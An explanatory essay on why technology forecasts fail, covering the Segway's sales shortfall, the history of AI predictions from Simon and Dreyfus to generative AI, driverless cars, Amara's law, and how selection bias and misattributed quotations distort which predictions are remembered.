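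Time reported in 2001 that Doerr also predicted the company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any other in history, but Fortune's *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (2020) attributes the forecast to Kamen.

The proposal's financial claims were inconsistent. Kleiner Perkins expected the company to be worth $5 billion within five years, which would have made Kamen's 85 percent share worth $4.25 billion. Kemper wrote that if the backers' projections were correct, Kamen would by then be richer than Bill Gates, who had tens of billions of dollars.

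Kamen said different things to different people. He told employees that he had "no doubts at all that this will revolutionize the world," according to a passage from Kemper's book in The New Atlantis' *America at 10 M.P.H.* After the leak, he told the public that the project was promising but not earth-shattering. At the launch, he told Time that the Segway would replace the car as the car had replaced the horse and buggy, but in the same interview he said that people in rich countries would buy a Segway in addition to a car. Salon's *Segway's assault on walking* (2001) pointed out the contradiction that week.

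His predictions about cities were more consistent. Kamen thought Segways would turn a 30-minute walk downtown into a 10-minute ride, making cars there unnecessary. On television, according to IEEE Spectrum, he said people would begin to take back the centers of their cities "if enough of these become part of the infrastructure." He came closest to a testable prediction when he staked his reputation on the claim that in ten years "this will be the way many people in many places get around." That sets a date, December 2011, but doesn't define "many."

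### Forecasts and sales

The company's plans were much more specific than its backers' speeches:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of $350 million in 2002 | The company's financial director | About $30 million in the first year |
| 50,000 to 100,000 machines in the first year | Company officials and press reports | About 6,000 |
| A factory able to make 40,000 a month by the end of 2002 | The company | 6,000 sold in the 21 months after the unveiling |
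| The fastest company ever to reach $1 billion in sales | Doerr | About 140,000 machines sold by the end of production in 2020 |

The 2002 forecast failed partly because the Segway launched late. The proposal gave January 2002 as the launch date, but the public could not buy a Segway until that November, according to Planetizen (2004), which summarizes a Baltimore Sun report. Judging the company by its sales of 6,000 in 21 months is therefore a little unfair, because ordinary customers could buy one for only the last ten. But even if all 6,000 were sold in those ten months, the average was 600 a month, or 1.5 percent of the factory's planned capacity.

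People sometimes cite a forecast of 10,000 Segways a week, a number that matches what the company hoped to manufacture. The New Atlantis reports that officials imagined 2,000 machines a day coming off the assembly line, or 10,000 in a five-day week. Slate gave a lower figure for the factory, 6,000 a week. The factory could have made all the Segways ever sold in 14 weeks at the higher rate, or 23 weeks at the lower one.

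Sales also failed to accelerate. If the company had sold 6,000 Segways by September 2003 and 140,000 by mid-2020, it sold an average of about 670 a month in between, hardly more than the 600 a month of its first ten months on public sale. The Space Review reports that it had sold fewer than 10,000 by the summer of 2004. That year The New Atlantis described the Segway as "just beginning to catch on" and blamed its poor start on unrealistic expectations. This was a reasonable guess, since slow starts are normal on an S-curve.

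At $5,000 each, 140,000 Segways would have brought in $700 million. Total sales would have reached $1 billion only if the average price was above about $7,100. Kamen had told Time that he would be disappointed to end up with only "a few billion-dollar niche markets."

### Why so few people bought one

At the 2000 meeting, Aileen Lee, who worked for Doerr, asked the marketing director to say in a phrase what the machine was for, in the way that a cell phone "allows wireless telephone communication." He could not, partly because the Segway did something that people could already do in several other ways.

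The Segway's price rose as the launch approached. At the 2000 meeting, Jobs talked about starting with a model at less than $2,000. A year later, Kamen was hoping for $3,000. Wilson puts the actual price at $4,950, though by 2004 the cheapest models cost nearly $3,000, according to The New Atlantis. Slate, as quoted in the Concord Monitor's *Why we're not known as the state that birthed Segway* (2021), blames the lack of market research and says nobody had ever told the people at DEKA that $5,000 was too much.

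A trip of a mile and a half takes 30 minutes on foot, about nine on a bicycle at 10 miles per hour and about seven on a Segway at 12.5, the speed Salon gave. Walking is free, and Wei noted in *Reinventing the Wheel*, a blog post about Kemper's book, that a bicycle cost $300 in Los Angeles. Choosing a Segway over a bicycle would mean paying more than $4,000 extra to save two minutes and avoid pedaling. Drivers would save nothing, since Kamen expected them to keep their cars.

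Doerr answered doubts about the price by noting that early PCs had cost $3,000 to $5,000. But people who wanted a home computer in 1980 had few cheaper options, while people who wanted to travel a mile and a half already had several cheaper ways to do it.

Kamen argued that bicycles were too slow for the street and too fast for the sidewalk, while Segways were safe among pedestrians. He said being hit by one was "like being hit by another pedestrian." This was hard to defend, because the Segway went as fast as many cyclists. A 170-pound person on an 80-pound Segway at 12.5 miles per hour has about 25 times the kinetic energy of the same person walking at three miles per hour.

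The company persuaded federal regulators, but state and local governments control sidewalks. Kamen bet that these governments would give in once police officers and mail carriers had ridden Segways for a year. Instead, San Francisco and Walt Disney World banned Segways from their sidewalks. MIT Technology Review's *The Best Segue for Segway* (2003) argued that a Segway without a sidewalk was like a BMW without an autobahn, and that the company needed political lobbying even more than engineering.

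Wei asked where a rider should leave a Segway, how to get it onto the subway and how to carry groceries on it. At 65 pounds or more, it was too heavy to carry up several flights of stairs every day. The New Atlantis put its real-world range at 5 to 12 miles per charge, well below the 17 the company advertised. That would still cover most errands, so range probably mattered less than weight.

Wei thought people underestimated how silly riders felt. The investor Paul Graham agreed, in an essay quoted in Techdirt's *Why Segway Failed To Reshape The World*. He argued that Kamen had raised money too easily, and that if the company had needed to sell a series of early versions to real customers, it would have quickly learned that passersby laughed at riders. Graham assumed that the company had run plenty of focus groups, but Slate's account suggests that secrecy ruled them out.

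It is hard to say how much each of these problems mattered, because nobody sold a cheap Segway in a city that welcomed it. But some of them reinforced one another. Segways would become really useful only after cities gave people somewhere to ride and park them. Cities had little reason to do that until many residents owned one, and few residents would pay thousands of dollars for a machine they might not be allowed to ride. Jobs's comparison with the PC fails here, because the first person to buy a PC could use it at home without anyone's permission.

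At the 2000 meeting, Bezos had suggested a way out of this circle. The company could start in Singapore, where it would need to convince only one government, and then show other countries the results. Jobs objected that the internet had made slow launches impossible, that the company would waste a lot of free publicity and that pirates would copy the machine. He thought a few college campuses would be better for a slow start, but he preferred a "big bang." When the Segway went on sale to the public, the company had no supportive test city, and riding the machine was not permitted everywhere else.

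### What anyone could have known in December 2001

Until the unveiling, outsiders had only the word of famous people who had seen the machine and, in most cases, wanted to invest in it. Within a week, Time had published the speed, range, weight and expected price, and explained that states and cities would decide whether Segways could use sidewalks. It also warned that after such a frenzy the public might ask, "Is that all it is?", and that many people might see no reason to spend $3,000 on something they had lived happily without.

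Some of the doubts came from admirers. In the same article Bezos called walking "a superb mechanism for getting around" and driving good for long trips, and wondered whether anyone needed something in between. Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, expected the company to do well with corporate customers but feared lawsuits and thought consumers would be harder to win over. Bezos and Grove were both too optimistic about the corporate market. It became the Segway's main market, but sales to police forces, security companies and tour operators fell far short of the factory's capacity.

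Christopher Orlet was blunter in Salon on December 7, arguing that the Segway would not replace cars, buses or trains and that "what it will replace is walking." He nevertheless expected Kamen to find "a big, fat market," because Americans dislike walking. Orlet was right that the Segway competed with walking, but he overestimated how much people would pay to avoid it.

There was reason to doubt that the company would sell 40,000 Segways a month even before the final price, the bans, the shorter range and the software fault that led it to recall nearly every Segway in September 2003 became known. At $3,000 each, selling 40,000 a month would have meant sales of $1.4 billion a year for a vehicle that would not replace the buyer's car and that many cities might keep off the sidewalk.

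### Shared scooters

In 2017 a company called Bird began leaving electric scooters on the sidewalks of Santa Monica, California, for anyone to unlock with a phone and ride for a few dollars. Competitors followed, and shared scooters spread to cities around the world. Americans took 38.5 million trips on them in 2018 and 86 million in 2019, according to the National Association of City Transportation Officials. The 2019 total is equal to more than 600 trips for every Segway ever sold.

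Shared scooters removed most of the obstacles that had held back the Segway. Riders paid by the trip, so they could try one without spending thousands of dollars. They left the scooter wherever they got off, and the company charged it. Riders balanced the scooters themselves, as they would a bicycle, so the machines needed no balancing system and were much lighter and cheaper. The self-balancing technology that had impressed investors turned out to be unnecessary for most short trips.

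A cheaper rival was easy to imagine. In 2001 Time predicted a flood of simpler, cheaper imitations if the Segway succeeded, and in 2004 The New Atlantis reported an "explosion of interest" in gas and battery scooters. Kamen's company preferred not to call its own product a scooter, but Ninebot, the Chinese firm that bought Segway in 2015, now sells scooters.

Shared scooters did not solve the sidewalk problem. Rental companies often put them on the streets before dealing with city governments, and pedestrians complained about reckless riders and scooters blocking their way. In April 2023, 89 percent of voters in a Paris referendum chose to end scooter rentals, although turnout was only about 7 percent. The city ended the rentals that September.

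Kamen was therefore right that many people wanted a small electric vehicle for trips too long to walk and too short to drive, but wrong about which vehicle and about whether people would buy it at the price he needed to charge. His ten-year deadline passed in 2011, about six years before shared scooters appeared.

The evidence for his larger vision of city centers without cars is much weaker. Even in 2019, Americans averaged only one shared-scooter trip a year for every four people, while most traveled several times a day by other means. Some cities have restricted cars downtown, but scooters give little reason to think that a popular new vehicle would bring about such restrictions. Paris had both cars and shared scooters on its streets, and its voters chose to remove the scooters.

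## Technologies that succeeded after being written off

The Segway's backers expected too much of a machine that worked. People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a disappointing technology will never succeed. AI is the best-documented example. Governments cut its funding in the 1960s and 1970s, investors lost interest after the expert systems boom, and in 2024 and 2025 some commentators thought its latest wave was fading. Many of the critics were right about the programs they had examined, but their criticisms did not apply to the methods researchers adopted later.

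### What Dreyfus got right

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field's progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found that in every branch of the field, an impressive early success had led to confident claims and then little further progress.

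The chess program that Simon helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, in 35 moves. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting close to good translations. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

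Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause, and used chess to explain it. Suppose a programmer wants to define "danger." A piece might be in danger if an opponent can capture it, but that depends on whether another piece defends it, whether the capture would expose the opponent to checkmate, who is ahead and what stage the game has reached. Those conditions depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger, so a complete definition is circular, and a crude one makes the program play badly. Human players avoid the problem by making their idea of danger only as precise as the next move requires.

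Dreyfus therefore expected programs to do well at logic and simple games, where every rule is explicit, and to make almost no progress with everyday language, riddles or the recognition of distorted patterns. That was a good forecast for the next few decades, including the expert systems boom. Muehlhauser read the paper half a century later, expecting to find it weak, and judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons." But Dreyfus underestimated what the old methods could do with more computing power. He thought ordinary programs would make only limited progress in chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second.

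### The computer that Shannon imagined

Dreyfus wrote that progress on the harder tasks "must await computers of an entirely different sort," and that the only existing example was the human brain. He did not write that machines could never be intelligent. He supported his view with a remark that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made in a 1961 panel discussion. Shannon said that each part of an ordinary computer has a definite job and a single wrong connection usually causes errors, while the brain keeps working even when many of its parts fail. He suspected that efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition would need a design in which groups of parts worked together and no single part had an easily described job. He warned that people might find such a machine very hard to invent.

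That is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. A training program shows the network examples and adjusts the weights a little after each one to improve its answers, so nobody has to write down what "danger" means. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described neural networks as the rival school of early AI. Simon's school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, while the neural network school took learning as its model and relied on statistics.

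Researchers wrote off neural networks as well. Shannon expected no spectacular results from them for a decade or two, partly because simulated networks had at most a few thousand units, while the brain has billions. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs of what simple networks could not do. Research funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing," according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

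A small example shows the kind of limit they had in mind. A basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on:

- With only the first input on, the total is *w*₁, so *w*₁ must be greater than *t*.
- With only the second on, the total is *w*₂, so *w*₂ must also be greater than *t*.
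- With neither on, the total is 0 and the unit should stay off, so *t* cannot be negative.
- With both on, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂. That is more than 2*t*, and therefore more than *t*, so the unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights lets a single unit detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, but adding another layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on only if both are, and a final unit subtracts the "both" signal from the "at least one" signal. The 1969 proof about the single unit is still valid, but it does not apply to this larger network. Researchers had a good way to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but they did not have enough data or fast enough chips until the 2010s.

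Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware. He contended that machines with humanlike flexibility "could not be digital computers," but neural networks are programs that run on digital chips. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus meant digital computers programmed with the methods of the day. That reading seems generous, since Dreyfus also looked forward to "non-digital automata." Shannon had been more careful. He said that a computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, though usually more slowly.

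### Objections to a method and objections to a goal

Papert made one lasting point in his long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He argued that Dreyfus could not imagine how a particular algorithm would do a task and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Funders then drew much the same conclusion about neural networks from Papert's own proofs about simple ones.

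An example with invented numbers shows how much an objection like Dreyfus's should change a forecast. Suppose someone in 1965 thinks rule-based programs have a 30 percent chance of producing a machine that handles everyday language, whatever the deadline. They also think researchers are unlikely to succeed within ten years using a method nobody has worked out yet, but quite likely to do so within sixty. Then they read Dreyfus and lower the chance for rule-based programs to zero.

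| Deadline | Chance that another method succeeds | Overall chance before reading Dreyfus | Overall chance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 34% | 5% |
| 60 years | 60% | 72% | 60% |

Over ten years, the chance that both approaches fail is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 66 percent, so the overall chance of success is about 34 percent. The same argument eliminates most of the ten-year chance but takes only 12 points off the sixty-year one. A reader in 1965 could soundly infer that Simon's predictions would fail, but not that AI would never work.

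An objection to a goal is strong when it applies to every method of reaching it. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. Dreyfus had no such argument, since by his own account the brain already did what he thought computers could not. Lack of demand is also a strong objection, as with the Segway, since better gyroscopes would not have sold many more of them.

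Giving up on a method can still be sensible. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect." The government canceled all its funding for the work. The committee was right about the near term, and free online translation did not reach a mass audience until about forty years later. Continued funding might have brought that forward, or it might only have paid for more work on stalled methods.

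At the 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the committee, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He didn't claim that it was impossible. Muehlhauser thinks someone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time would probably have come to share Shannon and Pierce's caution.

### Generative AI after the peak

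Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, became famous when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By June 2024 Gartner had placed it past the peak of the hype cycle. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting 'Trough of Disillusionment'*, Gartner thought that in most cases it had "yet to deliver its anticipated business value." The Economist published an article about AI losing hype that August, and Gartner put generative AI in the trough of disillusionment in 2025.

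There was real disappointment behind this. In the spring of 2025, Quagliotto's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, in The Economist, reported that 42 percent of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The head of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, admitted cutting too many customer-service jobs and was hiring again. John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, expected the trough to last until the end of 2026.

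The same article reported that about 800 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, were using ChatGPT every week, twice as many as in February. Linden and Fenn's 2003 explanation of the hype cycle put adoption in the trough at under 5 percent of the target audience. Generative AI could therefore be in the trough only if adoption meant companies building it into their operations, not use by the public.

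Researchers at two Spanish universities tested Gartner's placement against venture capital investment, the number of new companies, web traffic, Google searches and media coverage. They found growth where the model predicts decline, according to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*. Web traffic dipped in mid-2023, but the researchers suspected that this was because students were on vacation. The study is good evidence that attention and investment held up, but weaker evidence about disappointment inside companies, because none of the five measures shows whether managers thought a project was worth the money. Gartner and the researchers could both be right, because it has long been unclear whether the vertical axis of Gartner's chart represents how much people talk about a technology or how much they expect of it.

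By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and it was far more capable than in 2024. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

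Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and others used two separate tools to confirm that it proved the exact statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem has come true, though decades after the 1967 deadline.

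Gartner's complaint was about business value, and neither Gartner nor The Economist had predicted that AI would stop improving. A technology can lose hype while it gets better, and anyone who took "past the peak" or "in the trough" to mean that AI had stalled turned out to be badly wrong within about two years.

### Capability and financial return

Economists still disagree about whether AI will repay what companies are spending on it. Gartner (2026) reported in October that companies' worries about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth their cost. Only 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, though more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. That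 would not by itself show that agents had failed, since companies abandon plenty of ordinary software too.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that American investment in data centers and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, already more than the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the boom had added to GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Investment had risen above its earlier trend by about 1.3 percent of GDP, but roughly 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so the investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which make shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

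These figures measure the effect of building data centers and of the stock market boom, and leave out any gain from using AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, but that AI is still likely to have large and lasting effects. Others think the gains have already started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, describes the argument that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity suffers while companies reorganize around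 a new technology and then climbs. The two sides disagree mainly about what caused the recent improvement, and a few more years of data should help to settle the question.

Investors could lose money on AI even if the optimists are right about productivity, as investors did in the dot-com crash. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the planned AI construction would cost an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canals, the railroads or the telecom networks took. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. Their projected spending for 2026 exceeds $800 billion, which for the first time is more than their operating cash flow, so they increasingly depend on leases and borrowing. About two-thirds of the cost of a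 data center for training AI is computing equipment, and computer chips become obsolete quickly, whereas much of the fiber that carriers laid around 2000 was still useful years after its owners went bankrupt.

### Driverless cars

Many promises about driverless cars were due to come true around 2020. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* collects several. In 2015 Wang Jin of the Chinese company Baidu said it would be selling them to consumers by 2020. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that fully autonomous cars would provide "the majority" of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said it was "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla, since Teslas would soon drive themselves. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, once hoped his son would not need a license by 2020.

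Doubts about autonomous vehicles grew in stages. In 2016 Gartner kept them at the peak of its Hype Cycle chart but lengthened their time horizon from 5–10 years to more than 10, as Analytics India Magazine reported at the time. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," according to The Ringer (2019). In August 2020 *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020) called a driverless future "unlikely to become a reality in our lifetimes."

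Two months later Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

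That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Unusual situations on the road keep appearing long after a system handles the ordinary ones well, just as computer orders kept exposing gaps in R1's rules.

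Half a million rides a week is about one for every 700 Americans, so Zimmer's forecast was wrong about both the date and the scale. The claim that nobody alive would see driverless cars failed much faster, at least for taxis in some cities. It may yet prove right about a driverless car that people can buy and send anywhere, but 2020 was far too early to rule that out. Gartner's 2016 forecast of "more than 10 years" has held up best so far, since driverless cars did not become mainstream in that time. It was also easy to get right, because it ruled out only an early arrival and would be just as correct if driverless cars never became common.

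In 2005 Gartner placed tablet computers in the "trough of disillusionment" and predicted they would reach the mainstream in 5 to 10 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. Apple launched the iPad in 2010.

### Amara's law

People often explain such histories with Amara's law, that we expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, while Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* places it in the 1960s and says nobody is sure who said it first. The idea was circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 with periods of two and ten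 years, according to WIST (2023).

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the pattern to two errors. People excited about a technology overlook both the mundane reasons it has little effect at first and the way its consequences compound. Shannon described the second error in 1963, when he wrote that people extrapolate in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially.

The S-curves used earlier for the dot-com boom show when this reasoning works. Suppose a forecaster expects another 5% of the population to adopt a new technology each year. In one case everyone eventually adopts it, and in the other only a tenth of the population ever does.

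| Years after the start | Forecast | Actual use if the ceiling is 100% | Actual use if the ceiling is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 14 | 70% | 88% | 9.9% |

With the higher ceiling, the forecast is too high at first and too low later, as Amara's law predicts, but with the lower ceiling it is too high throughout, by a growing margin. In year four the two technologies look almost the same, so being told that early disappointment is normal and that the long run will be better doesn't help someone identify which one they are looking at.

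Backers of some technologies overestimated their short-run effects and overestimated their long-run effects even more. Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes in the 1960s, but only 14 entered service. The last one retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire of 1937, and Lisp machines disappeared even though they worked well. The Economist estimates that six in ten technologies that enter the "trough of disillusionment" never climb out. If that is right, such failures are more common than recoveries. Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, seems truer than it is because people usually quote it about the internet or the computer, whose long-run effects they already know to be large.

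The law also combines the errors of different people. In 1957 Simon expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that humans do, so he did not underestimate AI's long-run effect. Most of the people who did underestimate it came later and had watched the early predictions fail. The law sets no date for the end of the short run, so almost any history can be made to fit it.

Some recent AI forecasts don't fit Amara's law because they were too low in the short run. For example, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

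## Which predictions get amplified and remembered

Most people know past technology predictions only through famous examples, such as Simon's forecasts about AI or the remark about building cities around the Segway. These examples are a poor guide to how often forecasters are right because of how predictions become famous. First, someone has to make the prediction in public and get attention for it, and founders, investors and journalists all have reasons to favor bold claims. Years later, other people have to think it worth repeating, and they mostly repeat spectacular mistakes.

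### Who gets heard

Founders and investors profit when the public expects a lot from their technology. Feigenbaum, for example, stood to gain when he warned Americans about Japan's AI plans. People who doubt a technology rarely gain anything by saying so. Many of the engineers who knew that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days kept quiet, partly because the claim helped them get funding.

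Doubters often keep quiet even when speaking up carries no risk. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI do not mention how soon machines might match human intelligence. He thinks most early researchers may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but less motivated to write about it. Some support comes from a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach the intelligence of a human adult. About 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50.

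The best-known published forecasts came from the optimistic end of that range. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The survey came after several years of disappointment, so some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960.

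Journalists strengthen the effect, because a confident forecast makes a better story than a hedged one. Tetlock studied 284 experts and found that the best-known were, on average, less accurate than the more obscure ones.

Researchers who collect old forecasts inherit these problems and can add their own. The collection of AI forecasts that contains only three from 1971 to 1992 has 65 in all. Muehlhauser sorted them and found that 46, or about 70 percent, came from three groups:

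| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists | 18 |
| People whom one writer, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |

Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had assembled the collection. The institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks that people from another community, such as machine learning researchers, might have collected a fairly different set.

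The number 65 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 18 futurists read and argued with one another, so their forecasts amount to fewer than 18 independent opinions. Kruel's interviews are better in one respect, because he asked roughly the same questions of everyone, including people who might never have published a forecast otherwise, such as a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and a neurobiologist.

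### What gets remembered

Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 inventions as useless or impossible, and were right about 950 of them. An editor puts together a book of bad predictions. Correct dismissals of forgotten inventions make dull reading, so the editor prints 45 of the 50 wrong dismissals and only 5 of the right ones, perhaps because those 5 inventions had some success before they failed.

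| | Dismissals | In the book | Share printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Right | 950 | 5 | 0.53% |

Readers see that 45 of 50 experts were wrong, an error rate of 90 percent. The true rate is 5 percent.

Someone who knew how the editor chose could correct for it. The book contains 45 wrong dismissals and 5 right ones, so the odds that a dismissal in it is wrong are 9 to 1. The editor included 90 percent of the wrong dismissals but only 0.526 percent of the right ones, which multiplied the true odds by 171. Dividing 9 by 171 gives the true odds of 1 to 19, so 5 percent of the dismissals the editor chose from were wrong.

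Real readers don't know the ratio, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| How many times as likely a wrong dismissal is to be printed | True error rate, if the book shows 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 171 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |

The same book could therefore result whether experts are usually wrong or almost never wrong. A longer book would not help, because if the editor went through 10,000 dismissals in the same way, the book would have 500 entries and still show an error rate of 90 percent. The reliable remedy is to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out.

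An editor who collects failed promises will mislead readers about enthusiasts in the same way. Someone who reads both books may conclude that nobody can predict anything about technology, but neither book contains the information needed to judge that.

### Checking the famous quotations

The correction also depends on the experts having really made the predictions. *Who said that?*, a slide from a USENIX computing conference, lists five famous bad predictions with names and dates. Three of the five attributions are almost certainly false, and a fourth is disputed.

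Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is usually said to have remarked in 1943 that there is a world market for "maybe five computers." IBM believes the story grew out of something his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders on April 28, 1953. He was reporting good news about a single model, the IBM 701, a scientific computer that rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The company had taken its plans for the machine to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and got 18. The real forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, but it covered only one product and about 20 possible customers.

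In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, who edits the Yale Book of Quotations, asked readers to help trace the quotation. The earliest record he had found of the "world market" version was in *Facts and Fallacies*, a book of mistaken predictions published in 1981, 38 years after Watson supposedly said it.

The same book helped to spread the claim that Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented." Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, reports that he saw the quotation in a company's magazine advertisements and wrote to ask for its original source. The company named *Facts and Fallacies*, which gave no source, and *The Experts Speak* (1984), which cited *Facts and Fallacies*. The advertisements and both books therefore rested on a single unsupported sentence while seeming to confirm one another, much as two US agencies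 had repeated one company's number for internet traffic.

Duell's report for 1899 shows that he expected more inventions. In it, he cited the growth in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asked Congress to improve the patent system. According to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, Duell said in 1902 that all earlier advances would "appear totally insignificant" beside those of the new century. Popik also traced the attribution to Duell back to 1976, so it did not originate in *Facts and Fallacies*.

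The legend is much older than that. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found a version in an 1883 trade journal about a patent examiner who decided around 1843 that human inventiveness had reached its limit, resigned and took up portrait painting. Sass reports that the legend may have come from the 1843 report of an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end." Ellsworth was exaggerating for effect, and the rest of his report listed areas where he expected more patents.

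The disputed case is Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, the company that used R1. People say he told a convention in Boston in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the quotation to *The Experts Speak*, which relied on a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Ahl had worked at Digital and tried to persuade it to sell a personal computer, and Olsen's lack of enthusiasm helped end the plan. In a 1984 magazine article based on Ahl's memories, Olsen instead makes a similar remark at the company meeting about that plan.

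Olsen called the usual reading of the remark "ridiculous," since he had computers in his own home. According to Snopes, he meant that nobody would want a central computer running the household, including the lights and meals. It is hard to know what Olsen said, because Ahl had a grievance, Olsen had a reputation to protect, and both were describing events from years before. O'Toole also found what seems to be a clearer mistake by Olsen, whom Business Week apparently quoted in 1983 as predicting that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. O'Toole had seen only an online extract, not the printed page. If the quotation is accurate, Olsen saw a real problem but did not expect networks to solve it soon.

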